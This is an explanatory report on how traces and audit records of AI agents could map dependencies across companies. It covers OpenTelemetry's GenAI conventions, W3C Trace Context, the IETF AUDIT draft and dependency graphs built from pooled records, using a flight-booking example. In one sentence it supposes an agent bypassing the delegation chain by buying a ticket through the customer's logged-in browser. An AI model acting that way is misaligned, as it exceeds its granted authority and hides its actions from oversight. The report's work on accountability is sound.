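The airline can learn from a signed request whose agent is asking for fares. If a booking takes two minutes or ends with the wrong ticket, the agency's engineers can look at a trace to find out what their agent did, in what order, and which step went wrong.

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a call to the model, with a start time, an end time and attributes, which are named facts about the operation. A span also carries the ID of the operation that led to it, so software can arrange the spans from one task into a tree.

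Many companies make their traces with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes tools and formats for monitoring software. Separate authors write the code that records traces, called instrumentation, in different programming languages (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Their records are comparable only if they describe the same thing in the same way. If one program stores a model's name under "model" and another under "llm_name", a search for one will miss the other. A semantic convention prevents this by setting one name for each kind of information.

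OpenTelemetry is writing such conventions for generative AI. According to its *AI Agent Observability*, one motive was to avoid lock-in, where a company can't easily change monitoring tools because its records are in one vendor's format.

### One span for each kind of operation

An "invoke agent" span covers one run of an agent. It can include the agent's name, ID, version, model and provider. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes agents that run inside the caller's program from remote agents called over a network.

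The agent's calls to the model get their own spans. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, such a span can record the provider, the model requested, the model that produced the response, the server's address, why the model stopped, and the number of input and output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and that providers usually charge for.

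A retrieval span records a search for information to give to the model, such as a search of a database of baggage rules. An "execute tool" span records a tool call, including the tool's name, its type and the call's ID.

Many agents use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. MCP has its own tracing conventions, and MCP instrumentation can record a tool call as an MCP span instead of a general tool span.

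### The Lisbon booking as a tree

Call the model provider ModelCo and the payment company PayCo. The agency's trace of the booking might then look like this, with only some of the attributes shown:

```text
invoke_agent booking-agent
│    gen_ai.agent.id        = booking-agent-3
│    gen_ai.provider.name   = modelco
│    gen_ai.request.model   = modelco-large
│
├── chat modelco-large               (decides to ask for fares)
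│      gen_ai.provider.name        = modelco
│      gen_ai.request.model        = modelco-large
│      gen_ai.response.model       = modelco-large-2026-10
│      server.address              = api.modelco.example
│      gen_ai.usage.input_tokens   = 1850
│
├── invoke_agent airline-fares       (asks the airline's agent)
│      gen_ai.provider.name   = airline
│      server.address         = agent.airline.example
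│
├── retrieval baggage-rules          (checks the agency's notes)
│      gen_ai.data_source.id  = baggage-rules
│
├── chat modelco-large               (decides to pay)
│      same attributes as the first model call
│
└── execute_tool take_payment        (charges the customer)
    │    gen_ai.tool.name     = take_payment
    │
    └── POST                         (the web request behind the tool)
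           server.address     = api.payco.example
```

The agency can easily see its direct dependence on ModelCo, but not its indirect dependence through the airline. The conventions require a provider name on the span for the airline's agent, but the agency doesn't know which provider the airline uses. OpenTelemetry has a list of standard provider names and permits a custom value when none of them fits, so the agency's software might enter the airline's name. The span would then look complete without showing which provider the airline uses. The airline's own calls to ModelCo would be in the airline's trace, and the companies would have to pass identifiers along with their requests to join the two traces.

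PayCo appears in the trace only because other instrumentation recorded the web request. The conventions treat tool use as an internal operation, and the tool span has no attribute for the tool's address or operator. Without the request span, a reader would learn that the agent used a tool called "take_payment" but not which company the payment depended on.

### Which attributes are compulsory?

OpenTelemetry gives each attribute one of four levels. Instrumentation must always record a required attribute, and must record a conditionally required one when a stated condition holds. It should normally record a recommended attribute, and it records an opt-in attribute only if the operator turns it on. These levels apply only to those who choose to follow the conventions. The table gives the levels as of April 2026.

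| Attribute | Level | Use for a dependency map |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | Required | Separates model calls from other operations |
| gen_ai.provider.name | Required for agents and model calls; conditional for retrieval; absent from tool spans | Names the provider, though not always correctly |
| gen_ai.request.model | Conditional: if available | Shows which model the agent asked for |
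| gen_ai.response.model | Recommended | Shows which model answered |
| server.address | Recommended for model calls, retrieval and remote agents | Shows which service received the call |
| gen_ai.agent.id | Conditional: if applicable, on agent spans | Separates one agent's dependencies from another's |
| gen_ai.data_source.id | Conditional: when applicable, on retrieval spans | Identifies a data source, by a name that may be private to the company |
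| gen_ai.tool.name | Recommended, on tool spans | Weak clue to the tool provider |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens and output_tokens | Recommended | Rough measure of how much work goes to a provider |
| error.type | Conditional: if the operation failed | Helps to date an outage |
| gen_ai.input.messages and output.messages | Opt-in | Not needed |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments and result | Opt-in | Not needed |

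None of these attributes identifies the company that runs the agent, since the company reading the trace already knows. Anyone pooling traces from many companies would have to add the company's name. There is also no attribute for a fallback, so the agency's second model provider would appear only in the traces of bookings that used it.

Comparing dependencies by their token counts requires care. Under the conventions, the input count should include cached tokens, meaning text that the provider has stored from earlier calls. Some providers report this total, but for others the instrumentation has to add up several figures. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) warns developers that the recorded counts don't all mean the same thing and advises converting them to a common basis before comparing costs. Different models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens,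 so a provider with twice the tokens hasn't necessarily processed twice as much text.

### When the provider name is misleading

OpenTelemetry warns that the provider name reflects the instrumentation's "best knowledge" and may differ from the actual model provider. One reason is that many companies have copied the format of OpenAI's interface so that customers can switch to them without rewriting their software. An agent can therefore use OpenAI's client library to call a model that another company made and runs, and the instrumentation may record "openai" because it detects that library.

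The attribute also shows which provider's set of extra attributes the span uses. A call through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers, should therefore have the provider name "aws.bedrock", whichever developer made the model.

A made-up example shows how this could distort a count. Suppose 100 companies share their traces, and the provider name is "openai" for 50 of them, "anthropic" for 30 and "aws.bedrock" for 20. Ten of the "openai" companies use OpenAI's library to reach someone else's model, and 15 of the Bedrock customers use Anthropic's Claude. Someone who counted the labels would conclude that 50 companies depend on OpenAI and 30 on Claude, when the correct numbers are 40 and 45.

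A flaw in Claude could affect all 45 companies, but an outage of Anthropic's own service might stop only the 30 that call it directly, because the others reach Claude through Amazon. A useful map therefore has to record who made the model separately from who serves it. The provider name doesn't reliably identify either.

OpenTelemetry suggests that the model name and server address may help to identify the real system. They often should, but each has gaps. If the airline uses a customised version of ModelCo's model, the name recorded under the conventions should be more specific than the original's. A name like "airline-fares-2" identifies the custom model exactly but doesn't show that ModelCo made the original. The server address should be the one behind any intermediary, such as a gateway that handles all of a company's model calls, but the instrumentation may only have the gateway's address.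 Even a correct address doesn't show whose data centre the provider rents, so traces from Claude's and Grok's customers would not have settled whether a shared host caused the overlapping outages in September.

### Sampling

Storing every trace is expensive, so many operators keep only a sample. They can decide whether to keep a trace when the task starts, which takes little computing, or wait until it ends, which lets them keep the traces of slow and failed tasks.

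OpenTelemetry specifies that instrumentation should supply certain attributes of a model call when its span begins, because a sampling rule may use them to decide which calls to keep. These are the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. An operator could, for example, keep more of the calls to a new provider. For a tool span, the list contains only the operation, so the rule might not be able to distinguish a payment from a search for an airport code. A rule that runs at the start of a span also cannot select failures, because they have not happened yet.

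Random sampling is usually good enough to find a company's main provider, but it is much worse at finding rare dependencies. Suppose the agency handles 10,000 bookings in a month and keeps one trace in 100. During an outage, 50 bookings switch to the second model provider. The chance that the sample contains none of the 50 is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Anyone reading the traces would then probably conclude that the agency had no fallback, or at least that it had never worked.

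Sampling also makes companies harder to compare. If the agency keeps 1% of its traces and a rival keeps 10%, the rival will seem to make ten times as many model calls for the same amount of business. This is easy to correct if both companies disclose their rates and sample at random. But a company that keeps the traces of all its failures and few of its successes will look far less reliable than it is.

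### Prompts and outputs

OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation not record the text of instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, mainly because the text is often large, which makes it costly to store, and often sensitive. A customer's messages about a trip can contain personal data, and an engineer investigating why the agent is slow may not need access to them.

Operators who want the text can put it directly on the spans, or keep it in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers the first option suitable mainly for testing, or for systems where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with privacy rules. With the second option, the code that uploads the text should run even for tasks that the sampler drops, so a company could end up with a customer's messages but no trace of the booking.

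A single setting turns on text recording in an OpenTelemetry helper library for Python, according to NewReleases' *opentelemetry-util-genai 0.1b0*.

The default trace is useful for mapping dependencies, because it includes the provider, model and address, but it is much less useful for investigating an accident. If the customer gets a ticket for the 9th instead of the 10th, the date the agent sent is in the text of a message or the arguments of a tool call, and recording either is opt-in. The default trace would show only that the agent asked for fares and then paid, how long each step took, and that nothing reported an error.

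### Where the conventions stand

The conventions have changed quickly. The attribute for the provider was "gen_ai.system" until version 1.37 replaced it with "gen_ai.provider.name". According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.39 added MCP, 1.40 added retrieval, and 1.41 split the "invoke agent" span into one type for remote agents and another for agents inside the caller's program.

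The old and new field names will coexist for some time, partly by design. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells the makers of existing instrumentation to keep version 1.36 or earlier as the default and offer the newest version as an option. This avoids breaking customers' dashboards, but it means two companies can both follow OpenTelemetry's advice and record their provider in differently named fields. *Day 29｜展望*, a Taiwanese developer's guide (Fngi, 2026), warns that a dashboard that looks for one name can silently miss data stored under another. A map of dependencies built the same way might show companies that use the other name as having no provider.

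In mid-2026, the project moved the conventions for generative AI and MCP to a separate repository so they could develop at their own pace. Their status is still "Development", which means they aren't stable. The new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). In October, Fngi still described the conventions as unsettled, and thought they covered single model calls fairly well but were less mature in describing several agents working together.

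Companies can start tracing their agents without waiting for a release. A developer who uses OpenAI's Python library can turn on tracing with one line of code, Greptime notes, and community libraries cover Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. Some frameworks for building agents produce traces themselves, while others need add-ons. Adding tracing support for each new framework takes substantial engineering time. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the results.

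Model providers can produce traces too. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) describes a trial feature that exports traces from Claude to the customer. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of a tool that monitors programs from the Linux operating system and records which services they call, without changing the programs' source code. A company could use it to find dependencies that its developers did not think to record.

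### What do current logs capture?

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) is the best overview of research on agent logs. It reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, comparing 16 of them on how they record agents' activity and the others on how they organise or analyse the records.

The survey found that existing approaches record local activity well but links between agents much less consistently. Most capture individual calls to models and tools and connect them to the task they belong to. Tracing an exchange between agents requires recording both ends and preserving which agents took part and how they were related. One system in the survey does this by placing a gateway between agents and outside services. Another includes messages between agents in OpenTelemetry traces. For the Lisbon booking, the typical result would be a detailed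 log at the agency and perhaps another at the airline, with nothing to connect them.

Records include inputs, outputs and timings more often than an agent's reasoning or permissions. So a log may show what an agent paid for a ticket but not whether anyone had authorised it to spend that much.

Most approaches record from inside the agent's software. A few record from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system, which can capture activity that internal instrumentation misses. However, a record made from outside shows that a request left the machine but not which agent sent it or why. Wang and colleagues found only a few approaches that combined inside and outside recording.

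The most important warning for anyone who wants to pool records is that records in the same format can mean different things. Researchers have written converters that put logs from different systems into a common format, but each converter relies on someone's judgement about what the original entries meant. For instance, if a payment fails twice and then succeeds, the agency's software might record one tool call and the airline's software three. Both records could be valid, but using them to compare the two companies' use of PayCo would give the wrong result.

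These findings describe systems in research papers. The survey did not sample what companies do, and it excluded product documentation without enough technical detail, so ordinary practice could be better or worse. But even specialists have to clean their own logs before analysing them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, uses 1,247 records of AI systems attempting security challenges. All the records came from the same testing software, but the team still had to remove incomplete runs and standardise some of the fields.

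### Who receives the trace?

The agency decides where its traces go. It usually stores them in its own database or sends them to a monitoring company that it pays. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with a typical reason for collecting traces. An agent has taken 45 seconds to answer a simple question, and its operator wants to know whether the model, a slow tool or repeated attempts caused the delay. The conventions help the operator by standardising what a record looks like, but they don't require the operator to show it to anyone else.

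If the airline traces its agent in the same way, its database already contains spans that record ModelCo as the provider. But the conventions don't define a standard way for the agency to request that name.

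## Can a record follow a task across organisations?

The agency's trace of the Lisbon booking ends with a request to the airline's agent, and the airline's trace begins with the same request. To join the two traces, an engineer has to find that request in both. Matching by time would be unreliable at a busy airline, which may receive many similar requests every second. It works better if the agency attaches an ID to the request and the airline stores that ID with its own records.

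*Trace Context* (2021), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sets a common format for such IDs. W3C first endorsed the format in 2020. Until then, each maker of monitoring tools had its own format, so a trace could break wherever a task passed from one maker's tools to another's.

### What the header contains

A request that follows the standard has an extra header line called traceparent. The agency's request for fares might carry this one:

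```text
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

| Field | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | 4bf9…4736 | A number, normally random, that stays the same for the whole booking |
| Parent ID | 00f0…02b7 | The operation that sent this request, here the agency's span for asking the airline |
| Flags | 01 | The sender may have recorded this operation; 00 would mean that it didn't |

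A second header, tracestate, can hold up to 32 entries in which monitoring tools store IDs in their own formats. W3C forbids personal information in either header.

When the request arrives, the airline's software does the following:

1. It checks that the traceparent header is there and is valid. If not, it makes up a new trace ID, and the link to the agency is lost.
2. If the header is valid, the software keeps the trace ID and files its own first span under the parent ID it received.
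3. When the airline's agent calls ModelCo, the software sends the same trace ID but replaces the parent ID with the ID of the airline's own operation.
4. It can also change the flag to show whether the airline is recording.

Only these IDs travel with the request. Each company sends its own spans, with their timings and provider names, to its own monitoring system. The trace ID works like a reference number that two companies each write on their own paperwork.

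### What each company can reconstruct

The agency can now give the airline a trace ID and ask what happened to that request, and the airline's engineers can find it with a single search. That could shorten a dispute over a wrong date. But the agency's database still has no record of what the airline did between receiving the request and replying, and the agency can't tell whether the airline continued the trace.

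The airline can see that a request for fares and a later purchase belong to the same task, because they have the same trace ID. The parent ID points to a span at the agency, but the airline cannot look it up. The header doesn't identify the agency either, since the IDs are just numbers, so the airline needs a signature or an account to know which agency it is dealing with.

ModelCo may learn more than either of them. If both agents pass the header on when they call the model, ModelCo receives the same trace ID from two customers' accounts. It could then work out that the two companies are handling the same task, which it couldn't easily have known before. W3C mentions this kind of matching as a privacy risk, though it considers the risk theoretical.

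### Why many traces would not join up

W3C lets a company discard an incoming trace ID and start a new trace, but asks companies to do this as little as possible. The airline has good reasons to be careful with requests from strangers. If it recorded every request that callers flagged, an attacker could flood it with flagged requests and run up its monitoring bill. An attacker could also put one trace ID on thousands of unrelated requests and make the records useless. One solution would be for the airline to continue traces only for senders it has authenticated, such as agents that sign their requests.

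Sampling also breaks traces. Suppose the agency handles 10,000 bookings a month, and each company keeps one trace in 100, chosen independently. The chance that both keep the trace of any given booking is one in 10,000, so on average they would have one complete trace a month. If the airline followed the agency's flag instead, they would have about 100. W3C recommends following the flag but doesn't require it, partly because the receiver may not have the capacity to record every request its callers flag.

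One participant in an IETF meeting, Brian Trammell, wrote in the chat that passing trace IDs between programs works in closed environments but not in open ones (IETF draft minutes, 2026).

W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists two additions still in progress that August. One would let a server send trace information back with its reply, so the airline could tell the agency which ID it had used. The other, called Baggage, would carry properties that developers choose. The agency could use it to pass on the name of its model provider, but the airline's software would have to be set up to look for the name in the right place.

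### AUDIT: linking actions to instructions

Even a complete trace would leave out much of what the customer wants to know in a dispute, because a trace ID doesn't show who authorised what. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes records that would show this. The proposal, known as AUDIT, comes from Kühlewind at Ericsson, the telecoms company, and Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute.

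One of their examples closely resembles the Lisbon booking. A user asks a personal agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's. The user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and can't find out which of the three agents is at fault.

Under AUDIT, each party records its own behaviour, and no central observer watches them all. The draft defines four types of record.

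| Record | What it captures | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it takes effect | An agent buys the ticket |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and within what limits | The user's agent authorises the agency's agent to book |
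| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The user approves a higher price |

An auditor could compare these records step by step. If the user's agent passed on a price limit and the agency's agent left it out when it contacted the airline, the mistake happened at the agency. This works only if the records include the limit. The draft's sample delegation record has a field for constraints, but the only constraint in it is an expiry time.

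Kühlewind and Birkholz haven't fully settled who writes the action records. In one place they have the agent write them, while outside services produce separate "service records", which aren't among the four types. Elsewhere they want the tool or service to record the request as it received it. This matters in a dispute because an agent that bought the wrong ticket might also record the purchase wrongly.

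### The audit context and the delegation chain

A shared audit context links the records. It contains a trace ID and a reference to the previous event, much like traceparent. It also identifies the acting agent and the user it is acting for, and describes the agent's current permissions. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider W3C's format a possible basis, but it would need extending to hold this information. The context could travel in headers or in the access token an agent presents to a service.

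The context also includes the delegation chain, an ordered list of the user, agents and services that the authority has passed through. In the flight example, the chain would list the user, the personal agent, the agency's agent and the airline's agent, in that order. Each party may add to the list but may not remove or reorder earlier entries.

The draft has two versions of the chain. The protected version is in the access token and uses the nested list of actors from the token exchange standard. The other is a plain list in headers and records, where software can read it more easily. The two versions could differ, and a later specification would have to define how to reconcile them.

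The plain list is only as reliable as the companies that pass it on. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) says that for a chain to be trustworthy, the airline should be able to verify for itself that no agent passed on more authority than it had and that nobody along the way replaced the user with someone else. Token exchange guarantees neither over a long chain, and Reece finds no widely deployed system that meets the main requirements across companies. The draft also recommends that each company's records be hard to alter unnoticed and easy to combine with the others'. Most of its other requirements are mandatory.

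Even a perfect chain would leave gaps. As with signed requests, a valid key doesn't prove which business is behind it when the airline first deals with that business. An agent might also bypass the chain by buying the ticket through a browser in which the customer was already logged in, and the airline would then see only the customer.

### Attestation and transparency logs

A company can still write false records about itself or change them later. AUDIT has separate, optional protections against these two problems.

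Attestation is evidence of where a record came from. In the weakest form, the airline signs its own records. In a stronger form, the airline's server produces evidence of what software it was running and how it was configured, and an independent service checks that evidence. The customer could then have some confidence that the record came from the airline's normal booking software and not from a program written to produce records that suit the airline.

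A transparency log shows that a record existed at a certain time. The airline submits the record, or a fingerprint of it, to a log that accepts only additions, and gets a receipt. If the airline later rewrites the record because the customer has complained, the new version won't match the receipt.

Signing and logging a record is safer than doing only one, but even doing both doesn't guarantee that the record is true. If the airline signs a false record and logs it immediately, the receipt will prove only that the airline hasn't changed the record since logging it.

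Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer to have the records kept by a service that is independent of the agents. Alternatively, each company could keep its own records and send copies to the company it is dealing with, over their existing connection. This requires more trust, but the agency would at least receive the airline's records without having to ask for them.

### The calendar example

Kühlewind and Birkholz illustrate their format with an agent called agent-42, which manages a calendar for user-123. The token and the three records all contain the same trace ID.

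1. Agent-42 has an access token that lets it write to the calendar until 11:00. The token also contains the delegation chain, from user-123 to agent-42, and a reference to the conversation that led to the request.
2. At 10:00, the agent creates an event. An action record names the agent, the user, the calendar service and the operation, and refers to the same conversation.
3. At 10:01, the agent authorises a sub-agent to send email until 10:30. A delegation record names both agents and refers to the action record.
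4. At 10:02, the user gives the agent permission to write to the calendar as well as read it. An authorisation transition record stores the old and new permissions and gives the user's approval as the reason for the change.

The examples only illustrate what each record looks like, but reading them as a single run shows how an auditor might work. The agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user approved write access. According to the action record, it already had that access until 11:00, so either someone withdrew the permission in between or one of the records is wrong. The agent also let a sub-agent send email, although no record shows that agent-42 could do so itself. An auditor could not have noticed either issue from an ordinary log that contained only "event created".

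The examples don't name the model behind agent-42 or the company that runs the calendar service.

### What AUDIT cannot solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened at its end. It also fails if all the operators collude, and it doesn't ensure that the model behind an agent pursues the right goals.

A refusal is less serious in a dispute if the other side keeps good records. If the airline recorded nothing, the agency could still show what fare it had asked for and what the airline's agent had offered, but not why the agent had offered it. If the agency and its record-keeper colluded to hide a mistake, the airline's records might expose them. A refusal does more damage to a map of dependencies, because the agency can't identify the airline's model provider from its own records.

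AUDIT is also meant for use after the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave open whether the same records could help stop a bad purchase while it is happening.

### Will AUDIT become a standard?

Two individuals wrote the September 2026 draft, and the IETF has not adopted it. It expires on 11 March 2027 unless they update it.

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether to form a new working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Kühlewind argued that logs, tracing systems and authorisation systems each capture part of what happens, but don't link a user's intentions to the resulting actions across companies. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and its public history gives no reason.

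Later that month, the IETF held a session in Vienna on a broader proposal for agent communication protocols. In a non-binding show of hands, 154 people favoured forming a group with the proposed charter and 51 opposed it. But only 38 thought the charter's initial scope was correct, while 124 thought it wasn't, according to the IETF minutes. Many participants evidently wanted a group but didn't agree on what it should do. One participant, Ted Hardie, suggested concentrating on how to pass context between parties that don't fully trust each other, which would bring the work closer to AUDIT. Naveed Ihsanullah noted that credentials expire, so an audit long afterwards also needs a lasting record of who was responsible for the agent.

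AUDIT got its session at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November. The agenda set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter, and did not allow presentations of draft solutions. As of early December, it is unclear whether participants supported forming a group.

Identity specialist Heather Flanagan discussed the meeting soon afterwards in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026). She argues that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who gave it. For example, the airline may need to know that someone authorised the purchase, but not the full list of people and agents involved. A standard would therefore have to specify who can see which parts of the chain.

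### Who could require such records?

Whether a record can follow a task across organisations depends on who governs the agents. In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents run by one organisation, agents run by several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority.

A single company can require its own agents to use the IDs and logs that the framework recommends. Where several companies share a marketplace, its operator could make trace IDs and audit records a condition of joining. The agency and the airline could set similar terms in a contract. On the open internet, nobody can set such a condition, so companies depend on public standards that others choose to follow. Reid and colleagues count identity standards for agents among the infrastructure that is still missing.

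### Could the same records feed a map?

Traces can correct false conclusions drawn from a list of suppliers. Suppose the airline sends 60% of its model calls to ModelCo but uses another provider for every fare request. The list would link the agency to the airline and the airline to ModelCo, which suggests that an outage at ModelCo would stop the agency's bookings. Traces of real bookings would show that they don't depend on ModelCo.

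However, the airline can find this out from its own spans, which link each request for fares to the model call that followed. It could tell the agency which provider handles fare requests without sharing a trace ID or any customer's data. Shared IDs are essential for finding out what went wrong with one ticket, but totals from each company would work nearly as well for a map if companies broke them down by type of request.

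AUDIT's records would also need changes. The draft doesn't define a field for the model provider, and it reserves the strongest protections for "consequential" records, which might include a payment but not the routine model calls behind it. Attestation wouldn't fill the gap, because evidence about the airline's server doesn't cover a model that runs on ModelCo's. One of the draft's privacy measures would let a company replace the list of earlier agents with a code before passing it on, which would hide some of the links a map needs.

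An optional search interface is probably the most useful part for mapping. It would let an authorised auditor look up records by agent, tool or time range as well as by task. After an outage at PayCo, for instance, an auditor could search for every agent that had tried to call its payment tool that morning. The auditor would still need access to many companies' record stores to see how far the problem had spread.

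## What would pooled records reveal about exposures?

If many companies pooled their agents' records, with each company named, an analyst could turn the records into a graph. Each node, or point, would be a party such as a deployer, model provider or tool provider. Each directed edge, or arrow, would run from the party that makes a call to the party that receives it.

### From spans to arrows

The analyst starts with the spans that record calls to other companies and labels each span with the name of the company that supplied it, since that name isn't in the span. The agency's spans for the Lisbon booking produce arrows from the agency to ModelCo, PayCo and the airline. The airline's spans produce an arrow from the airline to ModelCo. The analyst can join the two sets without a shared trace ID, as long as the airline has the same name in both.

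The analyst then merges all the calls between the same two parties into one arrow and weights it either by volume, such as the number of calls or tokens that month, or by value, such as the price of the tickets that depended on those calls.

A party depends directly on another if one arrow leads from it to the other, and indirectly if the route takes two or more arrows. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on how risk spreads between agents, also defines indirect dependence by such routes, though its arrows run from supplier to user. The paper's basic model has no loops, but loops between companies are quite likely. For example, the airline's agent might ask the agency's agent to confirm a passenger's name while still working on the agency's request for fares.

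With thousands of parties, the analyst needs a matrix to find the routes. Call it G, and give it a row and a column for every party. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if party i calls party j, and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying G by itself gives G², whose entries are:

```text
(G²)ij = Gi1·G1j + Gi2·G2j + ... + Gin·Gnj
```

Each term is 1 only if party i calls some third party and that party calls party j, so the sum counts the chains of two calls from i to j. G³ counts chains of three calls, and so on. With n parties, the analyst can stop at the power n − 1, because any longer chain includes some party twice. Party i depends on party j, directly or indirectly, if the entry for i and j is above zero in at least one of these matrices, and this holds even when calls form loops.

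### Five deployers and two model providers

Deployers A, B and C call model provider M1. Deployers D and E call M2, and both also use a tool, T, whose own agent runs on M1. Assume for now that nobody can work without any of its suppliers. Without the rows and columns that contain only zeros, G looks like this:

```text
      T   M1   M2
A     0   1    0
B     0   1    0
C     0   1    0
D     1   0    1
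E     1   0    1
T     0   1    0
```

D's row has a 1 under T, and T's row has a 1 under M1, so G² has a 1 for D and M1. The same goes for E. There are no other chains of two calls, and G³ contains only zeros.

If each deployer looked up its model provider in its own records, three of the five would find M1. The pooled records, which include T's, show that all five depend on it. M1 couldn't have learned this from its own records, which list A, B, C and T as customers but don't mention D or E. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on the resilience of financial firms, describes a shared model as a dependency that firms "cannot see from their own vantage point".

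Suppose A opens an account with M2 and switches to it whenever M1 fails. A is now safer, but if the analyst simply adds an arrow from A to M2, the matrix will show A depending on both providers, which makes A look more exposed. The analyst has to mark the two arrows as alternatives and use a different rule, under which a party keeps working if all its essential suppliers work and at least one supplier in each group of alternatives does.

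Under that rule, an outage at M1 stops B and C directly. It also stops T, which stops D and E. Only A keeps running, so the count falls from five to four.

| Situation | An M1 outage stops | An M2 outage stops |
|---|---|---|
| As the deployers' separate records show it | A, B, C | D, E |
| Pooled records, no fallbacks | A, B, C, D, E | D, E |
| A can switch to M2 | B, C, D, E | D, E |
| T can switch to M2, and A has no fallback | A, B, C | D, E |

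A single fallback at T would protect two deployers, D and E, but neither would know to ask for it because neither knows what T runs on.

The calculation is less certain when dependencies are weighted. Suppose D needs T for 40% of its tasks, and T needs M1 for half of the requests it receives from all its customers. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that D needs M1 for 20% of its tasks, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 40% because D's requests may not be typical. To narrow that range, T would have to break down its totals by type of request, as the airline would for fares.

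### Why a count of calls is not an exposure

How often an agent calls a service indicates very little about how important that service is. The agency's agent calls ModelCo several times for each booking and PayCo only once, but it needs both to sell a ticket. It also searches for baggage rules once, a step the agency could probably skip.

Counting requests also measures work poorly. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two weeks of records from a large platform for agents, with 11.7 million model requests. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. Two of the platform's models received almost the same share of requests, 9.06% and 8.94%, but one typically used more than 13 times as much computing hardware as the other. Use was also uneven, with 5% of sessions accounting for 56.1% of requests. A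 deployer with a few heavy users could therefore look more dependent on a provider than a deployer that serves thousands of people.

On the same platform, running commands and searching or reading material made up 81% of tool calls. Calls through MCP, which can reach outside tools, made up 3.6%, and calls to sub-agents 1.7%. An analyst who kept only the most frequent calls might therefore discard most of the links to outside suppliers.

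Deployers can also reduce their calls without reducing their dependence. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of three agents in commercial use, found that different sessions often repeat the same tool requests, so storing the replies would save a lot of work. If the agency reused the airline's fares for ten minutes, its calls to the airline would drop sharply, but its sales would still stop soon after the airline's agent did.

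Fallbacks cause the opposite error, because an unused fallback produces no calls. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, most developers of AI applications keep "hot backups" with other providers that can take over at once. If so, most deployers resemble A after it opened its second account, and a graph made only from ordinary calls would badly overstate how many deployers an outage would stop.

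But a backup that works on a quiet day may not work when everyone needs it at once. Say M2 normally receives 100 requests a second and can serve up to 130. If M1 fails and its customers send M2 another 60, at least 30 of the 160 will go unserved, even if every customer switches over successfully. You couldn't see this in past traffic, because M2 has never received those extra requests. The risk also depends on when M1 fails. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of the daytime level, so a fallback that could handle the extra requests at night might not be able to during the day.

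To turn the graph into a map of exposures, deployers would have to declare some facts that their calls don't contain.

| Fact to declare | Why calls don't settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether a task can go ahead without the supplier | An essential call and an optional one look alike |
| The fallback, and what it runs on | It may never have received a call |
| How much work the fallback's provider has agreed to accept | Normal traffic doesn't reach the limit |
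| How long the deployer can wait | An hour's delay may ruin a sale but not a monthly report |
| What the deployer loses when a task stops | The price of a model call has little to do with the value of the task |

Declarations can be wrong too, and a company may sincerely list a fallback that doesn't work. Pooled records from past outages offer a partial check. If A declares that it can switch from M1 to M2, the records from the last M1 outage should show A's calls to M2 rising within minutes.

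### What tracing has shown inside Meta and Alibaba

Engineers have drawn such graphs within single companies for years. Large websites consist of thousands of small programs, or microservices, each of which does one job and calls others for the rest. One company controls all of a site's microservices, so pooling their records is much easier than pooling those of rival firms.

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) graphs Meta's services, with an arrow wherever one service had called another at least once. On 21 December 2022, the graph had 18,500 services and 393,622 arrows, although the paper's summary of its findings says only "over 180,000" arrows. Half the services had four callers or fewer. The service with the most callers, a vault that stores credentials for other services, had 14,084. Facebook and Instagram users would never notice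 the vault, but a service that needed a credential from it could be unable to work without it.

The vault's lead depended on what counted as a service. One of Meta's platforms registers each customer's machine-learning model as a separate service, and these models made up about 60% of all services on an average day. Without these models and one other unusual system, only 7,400 services remained, and a counter that helps to limit traffic had the most callers. A map of agents would similarly depend on what counts as an agent. The agency's booking agent could appear as one node, one node per version, or thousands of nodes if every running copy had its own.

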